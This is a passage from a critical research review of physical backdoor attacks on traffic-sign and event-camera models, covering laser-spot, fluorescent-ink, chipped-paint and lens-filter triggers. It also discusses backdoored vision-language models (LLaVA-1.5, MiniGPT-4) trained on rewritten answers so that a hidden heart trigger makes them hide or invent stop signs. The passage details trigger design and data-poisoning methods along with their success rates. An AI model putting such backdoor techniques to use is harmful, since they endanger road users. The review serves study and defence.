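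Xu and colleagues explain that random placement teaches the model to respond to the spot wherever it appears, as it did with the moving square on CIFAR-10. The way they took the photographs probably widened the gap, because they kept the laser off black text and other parts where it would make the sign hard to read, and many signs have their text or symbol in the middle.

The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, for ViT and GoogLeNet at three stages of the search. ViT divides a picture into patches and compares them, while GoogLeNet is an older convolutional network. Xu and colleagues chose the settings on ResNet-34, then used them to poison the training data for these two networks.

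| Network and colour | First guess | Random position added | Final settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, red | 31.3 | 62.4 | 70.7 |
| ViT, green | 52.3 | 87.6 | 90.3 |
| ViT, blue | 58.1 | 63.2 | 99.5 |
| GoogLeNet, red | 40.7 | 81.5 | 85.3 |
| GoogLeNet, green | 48.1 | 83.8 | 88.8 |
| GoogLeNet, blue | 57.2 | 70.9 | 89.8 |

Random placement accounted for most of the improvement with the red and green spots. The blue spot gained more from the later steps, and which step helped most depended on the network. Changing its size raised the success rate from 63.2% to 98.1% on ViT, but from 70.9% to 76.4% on GoogLeNet. Changing the opacity then added another 13.4 points on GoogLeNet.

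Spots of intermediate size worked best. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model may fail to detect a very small spot, while a very large one hides the parts of the sign that identify it. With a very large spot, the training images show a coloured patch and little of the sign, unlike a real photograph of a readable sign with a spot on it.

Opacity involves a similar trade-off, because a faint spot is hard for the model to detect and a solid one covers the part of the sign underneath. In a real photograph, strong daylight makes the spot look more transparent because the camera receives both laser light and daylight from the same part of the sign. For red and green spots, the attack's success did not rise steadily as the drawn spots became more solid.

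A bright centre imitates how a focused laser often looks to a camera. It improved the attack for the round red and green spots but not for the rectangular blue one. Xu and colleagues think the difference in shape is probably why.

Xu and colleagues also replaced 10 to 50 of the 806 drawn examples with real laser photographs, and the success rate was lower every time. They suggest that drawings can cover a wider range of appearances because the attacker controls their properties directly.

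Two other explanations are possible. The search had selected drawings that did well on the test photographs, an advantage the real examples lacked. The real photographs may also have differed from the TT100K pictures in sharpness, colour or framing. The model could have learned to connect some of those differences with the target label and so relied less on the spot. At most 6% of the poisoned examples changed, so the experiment does not show how a set made up mostly of real photographs would perform.

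### Success rates for one and two colours

With the final settings, the attack on ResNet-34 succeeded on 90.5% of the photographs with red laser spots, 93.2% of those with green and 95.3% of those with blue. Clean accuracy was between 95.9% and 96.3%, less than a percentage point below the clean model's. The attack success rate on the clean model was 0%, which is strong evidence that the poisoned data caused the result.

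Xu and colleagues do not report how often the clean model gave a lit sign some other wrong label. Readers need that figure to judge how much the backdoor adds to the danger, since AdvLB can fool a clean model with a laser alone. If the clean model classified nearly all the lit signs correctly, the backdoor would account for almost all the errors. If it often mistook them for other signs, the backdoor would mainly let the attacker choose the error.

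The same settings also worked on YOLOv8, with success rates of 83.2% for red, 88.2% for green and 96.5% for blue. Other versions of YOLO appear earlier in this report as object detectors, but this test used close-up photographs of single signs, so it does not measure whether the attack works when the model has to find the sign in a street scene.

The backdoors usually failed when the spot was a different colour from the one used in training. A model trained with red spots gave the target label to only 5% of the photographs with green spots, and a model trained with green spots gave it to 2% of those with red spots. Both spots are round, so the models must have relied heavily on colour.

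Xu and colleagues then trained one model with two triggers, red and green, each in half of the poisoned pictures. When both colours led to "stop and yield", red worked 85.6% of the time and green 89.2%. When red led to "stop and yield" and green to a speed limit sign, the rates were 80.3% and 84.9%, and clean accuracy was 95.0%. They attribute the lower rate for red to having fewer examples, since each trigger now appeared in 2.5% of the training pictures instead of 5%. In the version with two target labels, the model also had to learn which colour went with which sign.

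They report that this last version reduces clean accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, from 96.8% for the model with only the red trigger. But another table gives that model 95.9%, which would make the reduction 0.9 points. Either way the reduction is small, though a buyer who checked each type of sign separately might find larger drops, as in *BadNets*.

In their introduction, Xu and colleagues describe the danger of a car mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign, which could lead it to drive through a junction. The version of the attack with a speed limit as one of its targets comes closest to this danger, but it was the less successful version. Their main experiment makes other signs look like "stop and yield", which is also dangerous because a car could stop without reason on a fast road.

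The failures, which included a blue spot that looked like an arrow and spots that were too bright or too dim, fit what the search found about size and opacity. Xu and colleagues also write that lasers withstand strong light, rain and fog, but they report no separate tests in those conditions.

### Choosing the settings on the test photographs

The published search procedure trains a model for each candidate setting, measures its attack success rate on the real laser photographs, and keeps the setting with the highest rate. Xu and colleagues use the same 676 photographs for their main results, and the paper describes no separate held-out test set.

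This makes the final scores somewhat too favourable, because some settings will score best partly by luck. With about 220 photographs per colour, if the true success rate were 90%, chance would typically move the score by about two percentage points in either direction. The real uncertainty is larger, because Xu and colleagues took two to five photographs for each arrangement of laser and camera, and photographs from the same arrangement tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the typical variation would be about 3 to 4.5 points.

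An error of this size cannot explain a rise from below 40% to above 90%. When Xu and colleagues chose size before position, the search reached similar success rates of 87.1% for red, 90.1% for green and 95.3% for blue, although the final settings for red and green changed. They take the lower scores for red and green as evidence that the order matters, but the differences correspond to only about eight red photographs and seven green ones. It seems more important that several settings gave success rates near 90%, because this means the attack does not depend on one combination.

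The similarity of the photographs is a bigger concern than luck. They all come from one project that used one phone, the same three lasers and one method of aiming. Settings that suit these photographs may work less well with another camera. The tests on ViT, GoogLeNet and YOLOv8 do not rule this out, because they used the same photographs.

The procedure also undermines one reason for drawing the spots, which was to avoid photographing real ones, because an attacker needs real laser photographs to choose the drawings. Without them, the attacker would have to rely on a first guess and general knowledge, such as the published finding that varied positions make a trigger more reliable. The success rates in the middle column of the table, from 62.4% to 87.6%, give a rough idea of how well that might work. Even these may be too high, since the first guess happened to include the size that later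 proved best for red and green.

### From a phone photograph to a moving car

All the test images were still photographs, taken on a phone from 5 to 30 metres away. Xu and colleagues cropped each one so that the whole sign was centred and filled most of the picture. They say they cleaned the collection, but not whether they discarded any photographs. They give success rates by colour but not by distance, angle or time of day, so a high average could hide poor results at 30 metres.

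A car would have to find the sign and crop the image around it on its own. A bright spot could interfere with that step, much as flicker stripes kept face-detection software from finding some faces. A poorly placed crop would also change the spot's size and position in the picture, although random placement in training should help with changes in position.

The backdoor relies on colour, and some car cameras record less colour information than a phone does. In their images, red and green spots could look more alike, and either could look less like the drawings in the training data. Exposure also differs, because phones set it to make a pleasing photograph, while car cameras must handle a scene that changes quickly.

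A moving car's camera would record the sign many times as the car approaches, which gives the backdoor many chances to activate. But errors in some frames may have no effect on the car, as Wang and colleagues found with stop signs. The 90.5 to 95.3% success rates don't give the success rate for a whole approach, because the frames are not independent. If the spot is too dim in one frame, it will probably be too dim in the next.

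The attacker would also have to hold the spot steady on a distant sign at the right time. Xu and colleagues show that one person can light a sign from more than 30 metres away while another photographs it. They do not test whether one person could do this for an approaching car, or how quickly the light could move between signs, although they present that mobility as one of the laser's main advantages. *FIGhost* points out that people can also see the laser and trace it to the attacker.

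Xu and colleagues concede that attackers may have no direct financial reason to target self-driving cars. They use traffic signs as a test case for a method they expect to work in other applications, such as face recognition, but they did not test any of those.

### Later work with light

No replication of LaserGuider or other study of laser spots as backdoor triggers seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The closest later papers, *FIGhost* and *FRBAT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), also describe backdoors in traffic-sign models, but their triggers are drawn in fluorescent ink that shows only when the attacker shines ultraviolet light on the sign.

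Other researchers have used invisible light against models without a backdoor. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, used a display that draws changing patterns in near-infrared light, which some cameras record. They tested it on two traffic signs and 12 models at distances of up to 20 metres. *Invisible Reflections* (2024) had described a similar attack that uses reflected infrared laser light and works on cameras without an infrared filter.

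Neither infrared attack poisons training data, so they show only that invisible light can reach a sign classifier through some cameras. People at the roadside would not see an infrared spot used as a backdoor trigger, but a filter that blocks infrared light should stop it. Kühr and colleagues recommend such filters against their own attack.

In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) used a light signal to activate malicious software inside a LiDAR scanner on a moving vehicle. They distinguish this from a neural backdoor because the software changes the sensor's data and does not modify the model.

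LaserMark is public, so other researchers could check part of the original result without going back to the street. They could choose the drawing settings using photographs of some signs and measure success only on photographs of the others. To test whether the attack works on a car, they would need new recordings from a car's camera as the car approaches a sign lit by the laser.

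## Traffic-sign triggers that people do not notice, 2025 to 2026

*FIGhost*, a paper on traffic-sign backdoors that appeared online in May 2025, describes a trigger painted on the sign in advance, in ink that is clear until ultraviolet light falls on it. The researchers wanted a trigger that an attacker could switch on and off like a laser without revealing the attacker's position. A laser spot leaves nothing behind on a sign, but people can see it while it is on and follow the light back to whoever holds the laser.

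### Ink that glows under ultraviolet light

A fluorescent molecule absorbs a photon, loses some of the energy as heat within a few nanoseconds, and emits the rest as a new photon. A photon's energy depends on its wavelength:

$$E=\frac{hc}{\lambda}$$

Here $h$ is Planck's constant, $c$ is the speed of light and $\lambda$ is the wavelength. The emitted photon has less energy than the absorbed one, so its wavelength is longer. An ultraviolet photon at 350 nanometres carries about 3.5 electronvolts, while a red one at 620 nanometres carries about 2.0. An ink can therefore absorb ultraviolet light, which people cannot see, and glow red or green.

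The glow is visible light, so any colour camera can record it, and the infrared filters that Kühr and colleagues recommend would not block it. People near the sign can also see the glow while the lamp is on, so the ink hides the trigger only before and after an attack.

Fluorescent ink can also fool models without a backdoor. In *ITPATCH*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) searched for coloured circles of ink that would make a model misread a sign, miss it, or detect a sign on a blank board. Yuan, Han and colleagues (2025) presented a later version, *The Fluorescent Veil*, at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Several of the same people worked on FIGhost, which has the same three aims but trains the model to respond to a mark chosen in advance.

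### One red heart, three kinds of error

In FIGhost, the attacker controls the whole training process and uploads the finished model for others to download. In the "hiding" version, the trigger makes the model detect no sign. In the "generative" version, it makes the model detect a blank white sign as a stop sign, and in the "misrecognition" version, it makes the model detect other signs as stop signs.

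The researchers chose the trigger by scoring examples of graffiti on real signs. They preferred common, small, easily drawn marks that used few colours, sat away from the centre and left the sign readable. A red heart in the upper half of the sign scored highest. Someone who saw it glow might take it for ordinary graffiti, although the paper describes no test with people.

Signs come in several shapes, and the heart has to fit on all of them. An upright triangle has the least room near the top, so the researchers calculated the largest square that fits there and used it as the limit for every sign:

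$$s=\frac{hw}{4h+2w}$$

Here $h$ and $w$ are the height and width of the box around the sign, and $s$ is the side of the square that holds the heart. If the box is square, $s$ is one sixth of its width, and the heart's square covers about 2.8% of the box. Larger hearts worked better in their tests. Moving the heart to the centre raised the success rate by only 0.91 percentage points on average, which they decided was not worth hiding part of the sign's symbol.

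They then had to teach the model what the heart looks like in different conditions. They photographed a real glowing heart under several combinations of surrounding light, distance and lamp strength. Photographing every combination would have taken too long, so they gave pairs of photographs to video-interpolation software, which generates the frames between a first and a last picture. Given a bright heart and a faint one, for example, it produces hearts of intermediate brightness. A program found the sign in each training picture and pasted a randomly chosen heart onto it. Xu and colleagues had drawn their laser spots from scratch instead of starting from photographs.

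For the physical test, the researchers took 104 phone photographs of lit signs. The phone and the lamp were both 5 metres from the sign, and the surrounding light was 1,000 lux, about as bright as an overcast day. They tested two object detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv11, and two vision-language models (which take images and text and answer in text), LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the attack success rates, in per cent, for models trained on German signs and then for models trained on Chinese signs.

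| Aim | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11 | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a sign | 99.0 / 96.2 | 98.1 / 97.1 | 100 / 95.2 | 97.1 / 94.2 |
| Invent a sign | 97.1 / 99.0 | 96.2 / 97.1 | 95.2 / 96.2 | 94.2 / 98.1 |
| Misread a sign | 100 / 100 | 96.2 / 97.1 | 100 / 100 | 96.2 / 99.0 |

Each photograph accounts for almost one percentage point, and the lowest score, 94.2%, means that the attack worked on 98 of the 104. Hiding worked better on the German models, and the other two aims worked better on the Chinese ones. The researchers suggest that this is because the Chinese dataset has more sign types, but most of the gaps are four photographs or fewer, which is too small to need an explanation.

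On ordinary signs, the detectors' mean average precision fell by only 0.14 points on average. More seriously, the paper gives no success rates for clean models shown the same lit signs. LaserGuider included that check, and it matters more here because Yuan and colleagues had already shown that glowing ink can confuse a clean model. A clean model probably wouldn't label so many different signs "stop", but it might well miss some of them, so the success rates for hiding signs are the hardest to attribute to the backdoor alone.

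### Two questions for a vision-language model

A detector has a fixed list of labels, so changing the label is enough to poison an example. A vision-language model answers in sentences, so the answers have to be rewritten. FIGhost asked each model what the sign in every picture was and what the vehicle should do, then used a second language model to change only the sign's name and the recommended action in the answers. In the hiding attack, for example, the new answers were that there is no traffic sign and that the vehicle should carry on as before.

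Training minimises this loss for each answer:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(r_t\mid x,q,r_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $q$ is the question, $r_t$ is the $t$-th word or part of a word in the answer, and $r_{<t}$ is everything before it. The model learns to give a high probability to each word of the attacker's answer when the heart is in the picture, and to each word of the normal answer otherwise. The researchers updated only a small part of each model's weights. They also set how much the clean and poisoned examples counted in training, which someone who only supplies data cannot do.

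The attack still worked, though less well, when a different model had written the answers. MiniGPT-4 then had to learn that model's writing style as well as the trigger. The success rate was above 79% when more than 4% of the examples were poisoned.

The backdoored models' answers sometimes described the trigger. One identified a stop sign "with a heart drawn on it", and another was an instruction to stop at a heart-shaped sign with the number 100 on it. A developer who read such answers would have a good clue to the backdoor, but a car that acted on them automatically would not alert anyone.

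These results are a weaker guide to driving than the detector results. LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 are general-purpose models from 2023, and the paper's examples include poor answers to signs without a trigger. LLaVA-1.5 recommended a complete stop before a 30 km/h zone and a left turn at a blank sign. The paper does not explain whether an attack had to change both answers to count as a success. It measures normal behaviour with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of an answer with a reference text. The score fell by about 0.02, but an answer with the wrong speed limit could still score well if the other words matched.

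### Random green polygons

Wu and colleagues assume a much weaker attacker in FRBAT, who can add poisoned pictures to a dataset but knows nothing about the model that someone will train on it. Their trigger is a patch of green ink with no fixed shape. To make each patch, a program picks four random points in a square canvas of side $L$ and calculates the area they enclose:

$$A=\frac{1}{2}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{4}\left(x_i\,y_{i+1}-x_{i+1}\,y_i\right)\right|$$

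The fifth point repeats the first to close the shape. If $A/L^2$ is close to the intended share (5% in the main tests), the program keeps the shape. Otherwise, it tries four new points. It fills the accepted shape with greens taken from photographs of real glowing ink and blends it faintly into a picture of a sign. As with the scattered mud in BadLANE, the model cannot rely on one outline, so the attacker doesn't have to paint accurately.

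This freedom may make accidental activation more likely. Wu and colleagues report no test of other green marks. Many US school and pedestrian-crossing signs, for example, have a fluorescent yellow-green background, and none of the study's three datasets came from the United States.

Poisoned pictures made up 5% of the training set. The table gives percentages averaged over four networks, two large and two designed for small devices. Wu and colleagues added the trigger to the test pictures in software.

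| Dataset | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy, backdoored model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (Germany) | 96.4 | 96.4 | 97.1 |
| BelgiumTS (Belgium) | 94.9 | 96.4 | 97.0 |
| CTSRD (China) | 74.3 | 75.8 | 97.6 |

The average success rate is about 97%, and the lowest for any single network is 95.1%. The result is convincing for the German and Belgian signs, but on the Chinese signs even the clean models misread about a quarter of the pictures, so a developer would be unlikely to put one in a car. The success rate for ResNet-18 on the German signs is 97.5% in the main comparison and 94.5% in a later one, at what seem to be the same settings. The paper does not explain the difference.

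With 1% of the pictures poisoned, the attack still succeeded 91.1% of the time on GTSRB but only 8.8% of the time on BelgiumTS. Wu and colleagues conclude that the attack is stronger on larger datasets, which makes sense because 1% of a larger dataset is more pictures. Size can't be the only factor, though, because the attack succeeded 72.8% of the time at the same rate on CTSRD, which is also small.

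The comparison of FRBAT with seven physical attacks consists of example pictures, a discussion of when each trigger is visible, and a table of properties such as whether the light needs focusing. The abstract mentions comparative experiments, but Wu and colleagues did not measure the seven attacks' success rates under the same conditions. Four of the seven, including the laser beam and the infrared attack, don't use a backdoor, and two others, traffic cones and mud on the road, came from lane detection. The comparison supports the conclusion that clear ink is harder to spot in advance than a sticker, but provides no evidence that the ink works more often.

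In the outdoor test, Wu and colleagues varied the attack distance from 1 to 4 metres and the angle by up to 25 degrees to either side. By day, the attack succeeded 90 to 100% of the time at 1 and 2 metres. At 3 and 4 metres, the pattern was not clearly visible, and they reported "N/A" instead of a success rate. At night, the attack succeeded 90 to 100% of the time up to 3 metres and 50 to 100% at 4 metres. Every rate is a multiple of 10%, which suggests about ten trials at each position. The daytime success rate beyond 2 metres was probably close to zero, because an attack that the attacker cannot see working is a failure for practical purposes.

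### Why daylight shortens the range

The ink adds light to the picture, and the model has to detect that light on top of whatever the sign already reflects. A rough formula for the contrast between the glow and the sign is:

$$C\approx k\,\frac{P}{E_{\text{amb}}\,d^2}$$

Here $P$ is the lamp's output, $d$ is its distance from the sign, $E_{\text{amb}}$ is the surrounding light, and $k$ depends on the ink, the sign and the shape of the beam. The lamp's light spreads out, so doubling its distance cuts the light on each patch of ink to about a quarter. If the model needs a minimum contrast, the lamp's maximum range is proportional to $\sqrt{P/E_{\text{amb}}}$. Direct sunlight can reach about 100,000 lux, a hundred times the level in FIGhost's main test, and would cut that range to a tenth.

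The beam spreads as much at night as it does by day, but the background light changes. Wu and colleagues nevertheless attribute the poor daytime results to the beam spreading in bright surroundings. Over a few metres of clear air, ultraviolet loses far less intensity to absorption and scattering than to spreading, although Yuan and colleagues say absorption and scattering are why the lamp must be close.

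The next table shows success rates in per cent at four light levels. The FIGhost models have a backdoor, unlike those in ITPATCH.

| Surrounding light | FIGhost, Faster R-CNN misreads | FIGhost, MiniGPT-4 misreads | ITPATCH, ResNet50 misreads | ITPATCH, YOLOv3 misses sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 lux | 100 | 96.2 | 99.4 | 83.6 |
| 1,000 lux | 100 | 96.2 | 94.3 | 69.2 |
| 2,000 lux | 92.3 | 91.4 | 90.6 | 53.8 |
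| 3,000 lux | 88.5 | 83.7 | 84.1 | 31.5 |

The backdoor mainly lets the attacker choose the wrong label, whereas ITPATCH counted any wrong label as a success. It does not seem to make misreading much more frequent. A backdoor could help more with hiding a sign, which was much harder in bright light without one, but FIGhost varied the light only in its misreading tests.

All these levels are dim by outdoor standards. In FIGhost's "sunny" test, the four models' success rates were between 91.4% and 96.2%. Faster R-CNN and the two vision-language models had higher rates in this test than at 3,000 lux, so the sign was probably in shade or the sun was low. The cloudy results are identical to those of the main test at 1,000 lux. Success rates were lower in rain (89.4% to 93.3%) and fog (87.5% to 92.3%).

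### A few metres from the sign

FIGhost's success rate fell sharply when the camera was more than 20 metres from the sign. The researchers argue that this hardly matters, because a car acts on a sign only once it is close enough to recognise it. That argument is doubtful for a hidden stop sign, because tracking software can remember a sign, as in the simulation by Wang and colleagues. A car that read the sign correctly at 40 metres might still stop even if the sign disappeared at 20. A false stop sign is more dangerous at short range, because the car could brake suddenly with another vehicle behind it.

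FRBAT's outdoor results are even less informative about traffic. A car at 50 km/h covers 4 metres in 0.3 seconds, so if the camera was as close to the sign as the lamp, the test covers only the last moment before the car passes. Wu and colleagues attribute the effect of distance to the lamp alone, so a camera farther away might have worked as well, but they did not report testing one.

Neither backdoor study gives success rates from a moving car. The closest evidence comes from Yuan and colleagues, who drove a Tesla towards inked signs on a closed road and ran its camera recordings through models on a separate computer. YOLOv3 detected a false stop sign in 98% of cases when the car was stationary and 83% at 15 km/h. The success rate for making a model misread a sign fell from 99% to 93% with ResNet50 and from 100% to 83% with GoogLeNet. These rates are still high, but 15 km/h is about the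 speed of a bicycle. In another test, they lit the sign only while one chosen vehicle passed. The attack mostly worked on that vehicle but failed at first, while the vehicle was still far away.

The lamp also weakens FIGhost's claim that nobody can trace the attack, because it has to be close to the glowing sign. The attack lost almost no effectiveness with the lamp within 5 metres of the sign, but it could fail when the lamp was more than 20 metres away. Xu and colleagues had aimed their laser from over 30 metres. An observer may not see the ultraviolet beam, but some lamps also give off purple light. An attacker can leave the lamp near the sign and control it remotely, but someone could then find it.

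Yuan and colleagues found that the ink became more visible over five days, although they say passing drivers and cameras still would not detect it. Wu and colleagues write that their trigger can stay hidden for long periods, but the test they describe is a one-minute video in which the model read the sign correctly with the lamp off and misread it with the lamp on.

### Access to the model and claims to be first

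Both ink attacks require someone to paint the sign beforehand, which is one of the difficulties Xu and colleagues wanted to avoid by using a laser. The attacker can paint it days earlier and does not have to touch it again during the attack. FRBAT needs less access to the model than FIGhost because poisoned data is enough. For FIGhost, a developer must download a finished model from the attacker. This gives the attacker far more control, but it depends on the developer trusting an unknown source.

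The two papers also make overlapping claims to be first. FIGhost claims to be "the first physical-world backdoor attack leveraging fluorescent ink as triggers", both in its May 2025 version and in the journal article that appeared online on 16 February 2026. Wu and colleagues published FRBAT in the AAAI proceedings on 14 March 2026, calling it "the first conditionally-visible physical backdoor attack" without citing FIGhost. On these dates, FIGhost used the ink first, and its heart is also visible only under the lamp. LaserGuider, from December 2024, had already used a trigger that is visible only when the attacker switches it on. FRBAT's broader claim therefore doesn't hold, but its results are useful because a separate group obtained them with weaker assumptions.

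### Chipped paint and coloured lenses

Triggers can also avoid suspicion by imitating ordinary wear. In *Stealthy Physical Backdoor Attacks against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems* (2025), Jiang, Li and colleagues used chipped paint at the edge of a sign as one trigger and a coloured filter over the car's camera as another. The attacker only supplies data, unlike in FIGhost, which some of the same researchers worked on. The team poisoned 5% of the training pictures of German and Chinese signs and tested the attack on ResNet50 and VGG16.

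To simulate the chips, a program finds the outline of the sign from its colours and edges and adds white pixels along the border. The filter shifts the red, green and blue values of the whole picture by fixed amounts:

$$x'=x+(t_r,\,t_g,\,t_b)$$

Here $x$ is the original picture and $t_r$, $t_g$ and $t_b$ are the shifts. Jiang and colleagues limited each shift to 0.15 to keep the change subtle. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, to search for effective shifts. With the filter in place, the model should misread one type of sign and still read the others correctly.

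When simulated in software, the paint chips succeeded 96.1 to 99.7% of the time and the filter 96.5 to 98.8%. Jiang and colleagues then imitated chipped paint on ten real signs and took 1,000 photographs, of which 91.5 to 93.5% activated the backdoor, depending on the network and dataset. Because there were only ten signs, this result is less certain than it would be with 1,000 photographs of different signs. Three real filters succeeded 90.5 to 96.2% of the time. The physical results list the same four clean accuracies for two networks on two datasets, which looks like a copying error.

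Their most useful test concerns accidental activation, because paint chips off real signs. A backdoor trained only on the intended triggers also responded to random chips or filters 75.7 to 87.7% of the time. Adding correctly labelled pictures with random chips or filters, equal to another 5% of the data, cut that rate to 0.07% or less, while the intended triggers still worked at least 96.3% of the time. Wenger and colleagues had used the same method to reduce false activations caused by bandanas, but less completely.

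This test ran in software, with random chips from the attacker's own program. Real wear exposes metal and rust, and the paper does not make clear how the chosen chips differ from random ones. Jiang and colleagues did not test sunsets or tinted windscreens, which can also shift the colours of a whole picture, much as a filter does.

They describe the filter as the first physical backdoor trigger placed on an in-vehicle camera. BadLANE used dirt on a robot's camera lens in 2024, and Oyama and colleagues disturbed the signal inside a camera in 2023, so the claim holds only for cameras in cars. An attacker has to reach the car to attach the filter, and a driver who cleans the camera may find it.

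## How event cameras record change, and the first triggers in their data, 2022 to 2024

The traffic-sign attacks used ordinary cameras, which record the brightness of every pixel at regular intervals. In an event camera, also called a dynamic vision sensor, each pixel works independently and sends a signal, called an event, only when its brightness changes. The camera therefore produces a stream of events instead of a series of pictures. Researchers began putting backdoor triggers into event recordings in 2022. At first they added the triggers in software after recording, so these early triggers are digital.

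### What an event records

Each event gives the pixel's position, the time and a polarity, which is ON if the pixel became brighter and OFF if it became darker. When a pixel reports an event, it also stores the current light level and compares later light with it. Gallego, Delbrück and colleagues (2019), in *Event-based Vision*, a survey of the field, write the condition for the next event as:

$$L(x_k,y_k,t_k)-L(x_k,y_k,t_k-\Delta t_k)=p_k\,C$$

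Here $L$ is the natural logarithm of the light intensity at the pixel $(x_k,y_k)$, $t_k$ is the time of the new event, and $\Delta t_k$ is the time since that pixel's previous event. $C$ is the threshold, and the polarity $p_k$ is $+1$ for ON and $-1$ for OFF.

Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the light rises from 100 units to 130, which increases its logarithm by $\ln 1.3$, or about 0.26. The pixel outputs an ON event when the light reaches about 122, where the increase is 0.2, and stores that level as its new reference. The rest of the rise adds only 0.06, too little for a second event. The pixel outputs nothing more while the light stays at 130, but it outputs an OFF event if the light falls back to 100.

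Because of the logarithm, events depend on the ratio between two light levels, not the difference. A rise from 1,000 to 1,300 also produces one ON event, but a rise from 1,000 to 1,030 changes the logarithm by only 0.03 and produces none. A lamp that adds a fixed amount of light therefore has less effect in bright surroundings. Daylight should weaken a light-based trigger for an event camera, as it weakened the glow of fluorescent ink for ordinary cameras.

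Many of the earlier physical triggers would look very different in event data. A sticker on a stop sign produces no events while the sign and the camera are both still. When the camera moves, the sticker's edges cross the pixels and produce events, but its plain interior produces hardly any. Events also contain no colour, so the red and green laser spots that models could tell apart in photographs would differ only in shape, brightness and timing.

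Event cameras record times to the microsecond, although their pixels respond more slowly. In one camera that Gallego and colleagues describe, a pixel could follow light that varied about 3,000 times a second in bright conditions, and about 300 times a second when the light was a thousand times dimmer. Users can usually set the threshold for an event to a brightness change of 10 to 50%. If they set it too low, electrical noise produces many false events. Recordings normally contain some stray events, so a few added by an attacker are harder to notice.

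### Event cameras in vehicles and robots

Event cameras are used on machines that move partly because they are fast. They also work across a wide range of brightness, about ten million to one, compared with a thousand to one for a standard camera. They use little power because they transmit nothing about the parts of the scene that stay the same. Gallego and colleagues list tracking, gesture recognition, depth estimation and mapping among the cameras' research uses, and mention plans by Samsung and Prophesee to mass-produce them.

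The clearest current example of event cameras in use outside the laboratory is in space. *Event-Based Vision in Space* (2026) reviews this work and lists commercial sensors from iniVation, Prophesee and Sony. *E-CHUM* (2025) covers event cameras that detect people and monitor city streets. Researchers have also mounted event cameras on cars to collect data, including the N-Cars dataset used in one of the backdoor studies below. These sources do not show how many cars or ground robots in ordinary service use event cameras in 2026, and a car that carries one to collect data does not necessarily use it to steer or brake.

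### Turning events into arrays

Most image classifiers need an input of fixed size, but an event recording can contain any number of events. Software therefore converts the stream into an array that resembles an image. The simplest version, an event frame, gives each pixel a value for ON, OFF or no event and discards the times. A time surface bases each pixel's value on the time of its latest event. A voxel grid keeps more of the timing by dividing the recording into $B$ time bins and sharing each event between the two nearest ones:

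$$V(x,y,b)=\sum_{k} p_k\,\max\big(0,\,1-|b-t_k^*|\big),\qquad t_k^*=(B-1)\,\frac{t_k-t_1}{t_N-t_1}$$

The sum covers the events at pixel $(x,y)$, and $b$ is the bin number, counted from zero. The second formula rescales the times so that the first event in the recording falls at 0 and the last at $B-1$. In a 100-millisecond recording with five bins, an ON event at 30 milliseconds has a rescaled time of 1.2, so it adds 0.8 to bin 1 and 0.2 to bin 2.

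The choice of array affects which triggers can work. Two recordings that have the same events at the same pixels and differ only in timing can produce identical event frames but different voxel grids. Converting recordings to event frames could therefore remove a trigger that consists only of timing.

### Spiking neural networks

A spiking neural network accepts this kind of data more directly. Its units send pulses at particular moments, whereas units in an ordinary network pass on continuously varying numbers. Developers are interested in spiking networks mainly because they can use much less energy.

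A common model of a unit is called leaky integrate-and-fire. Fu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Spikewhisper*, a paper on backdoors in spiking networks, write it as:

$$u_i^t=\lambda\,u_i^{t-1}+\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,o_j^{t-1}$$

Here $u_i^t$ is the charge that unit $i$ has accumulated at time step $t$. The value $o_j^{t-1}$ is 1 if unit $j$ sent a pulse at the previous step and 0 otherwise, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection. The factor $\lambda$, which is less than 1, makes old charge leak away. When the charge reaches a threshold, the unit sends a pulse and its charge drops.

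Suppose the threshold is 1, $\lambda$ is 0.8, and each incoming pulse adds 0.4. If pulses arrive at every step, the charge rises through 0.40, 0.72 and 0.98 to 1.18, and the unit fires on the fourth step. If one pulse arrives every four steps, most of the charge leaks away between pulses, so it never gets above 0.68 and the unit doesn't fire. The network can therefore respond to when pulses arrive as well as where, so an attacker can also use timing as a trigger.

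A pulse is all or nothing, so a tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change the output, and ordinary training has no gradient to follow. Developers instead use a surrogate gradient, which they calculate by replacing the sudden jump between no pulse and a pulse with a smooth approximation. Poisoned examples then affect training much as they do in an ordinary network.

The backdoor studies also grouped events into frames, usually 16, before giving them to a spiking network. Each pixel in a frame has one channel for ON and one for OFF, and each channel is either 0 or 1, so a pixel has only four possible values, which researchers usually display as four colours. A pixel in an ordinary colour image has more than 16 million. The attacker therefore has far fewer ways to disguise a trigger in one frame, but can vary it from frame to frame.

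### Squares, moving squares and generated noise

Backdoor research on event data began with a 2022 conference poster that used a fixed square and a moving square as triggers. Several of the same researchers then carried out a much larger study, *Sneaky Spikes* (Abad, Ersoy and colleagues, 2023), which tested four kinds of trigger on spiking networks. The attacker in this study is the firm that trains the network, as in the outsourcing scenario from *BadNets*.

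The experiments used four datasets. N-MNIST contains 70,000 recordings of handwritten digits shown on a screen, CIFAR10-DVS contains 10,000 recordings based on pictures of animals and vehicles, and N-Caltech101 covers 101 kinds of object. Only DVS128-Gesture shows people moving in front of the camera. It is also the smallest, with 1,176 training and 288 test recordings of 29 people making 11 gestures.

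The static trigger is a square with the same position and polarity in all 16 frames. The moving trigger is a similar square that shifts two pixels sideways in each frame. The table gives percentage results for settings that Abad and colleagues selected because they worked well. The first number in each pair is clean accuracy and the second is the attack success rate.

| Dataset | Accuracy without backdoor | Static square | Moving square |
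|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 99.4 | 99.4 / 100 | 99.3 / 100 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 68.3 | 67.7 / 100 | 68.2 / 100 |
| DVS128-Gesture | 92.5 | 92.0 / 99.3 | 92.0 / 95.8 |
| N-Caltech101 | 75.5 | 76.5 / 99.4 | 76.2 / 98.5 |

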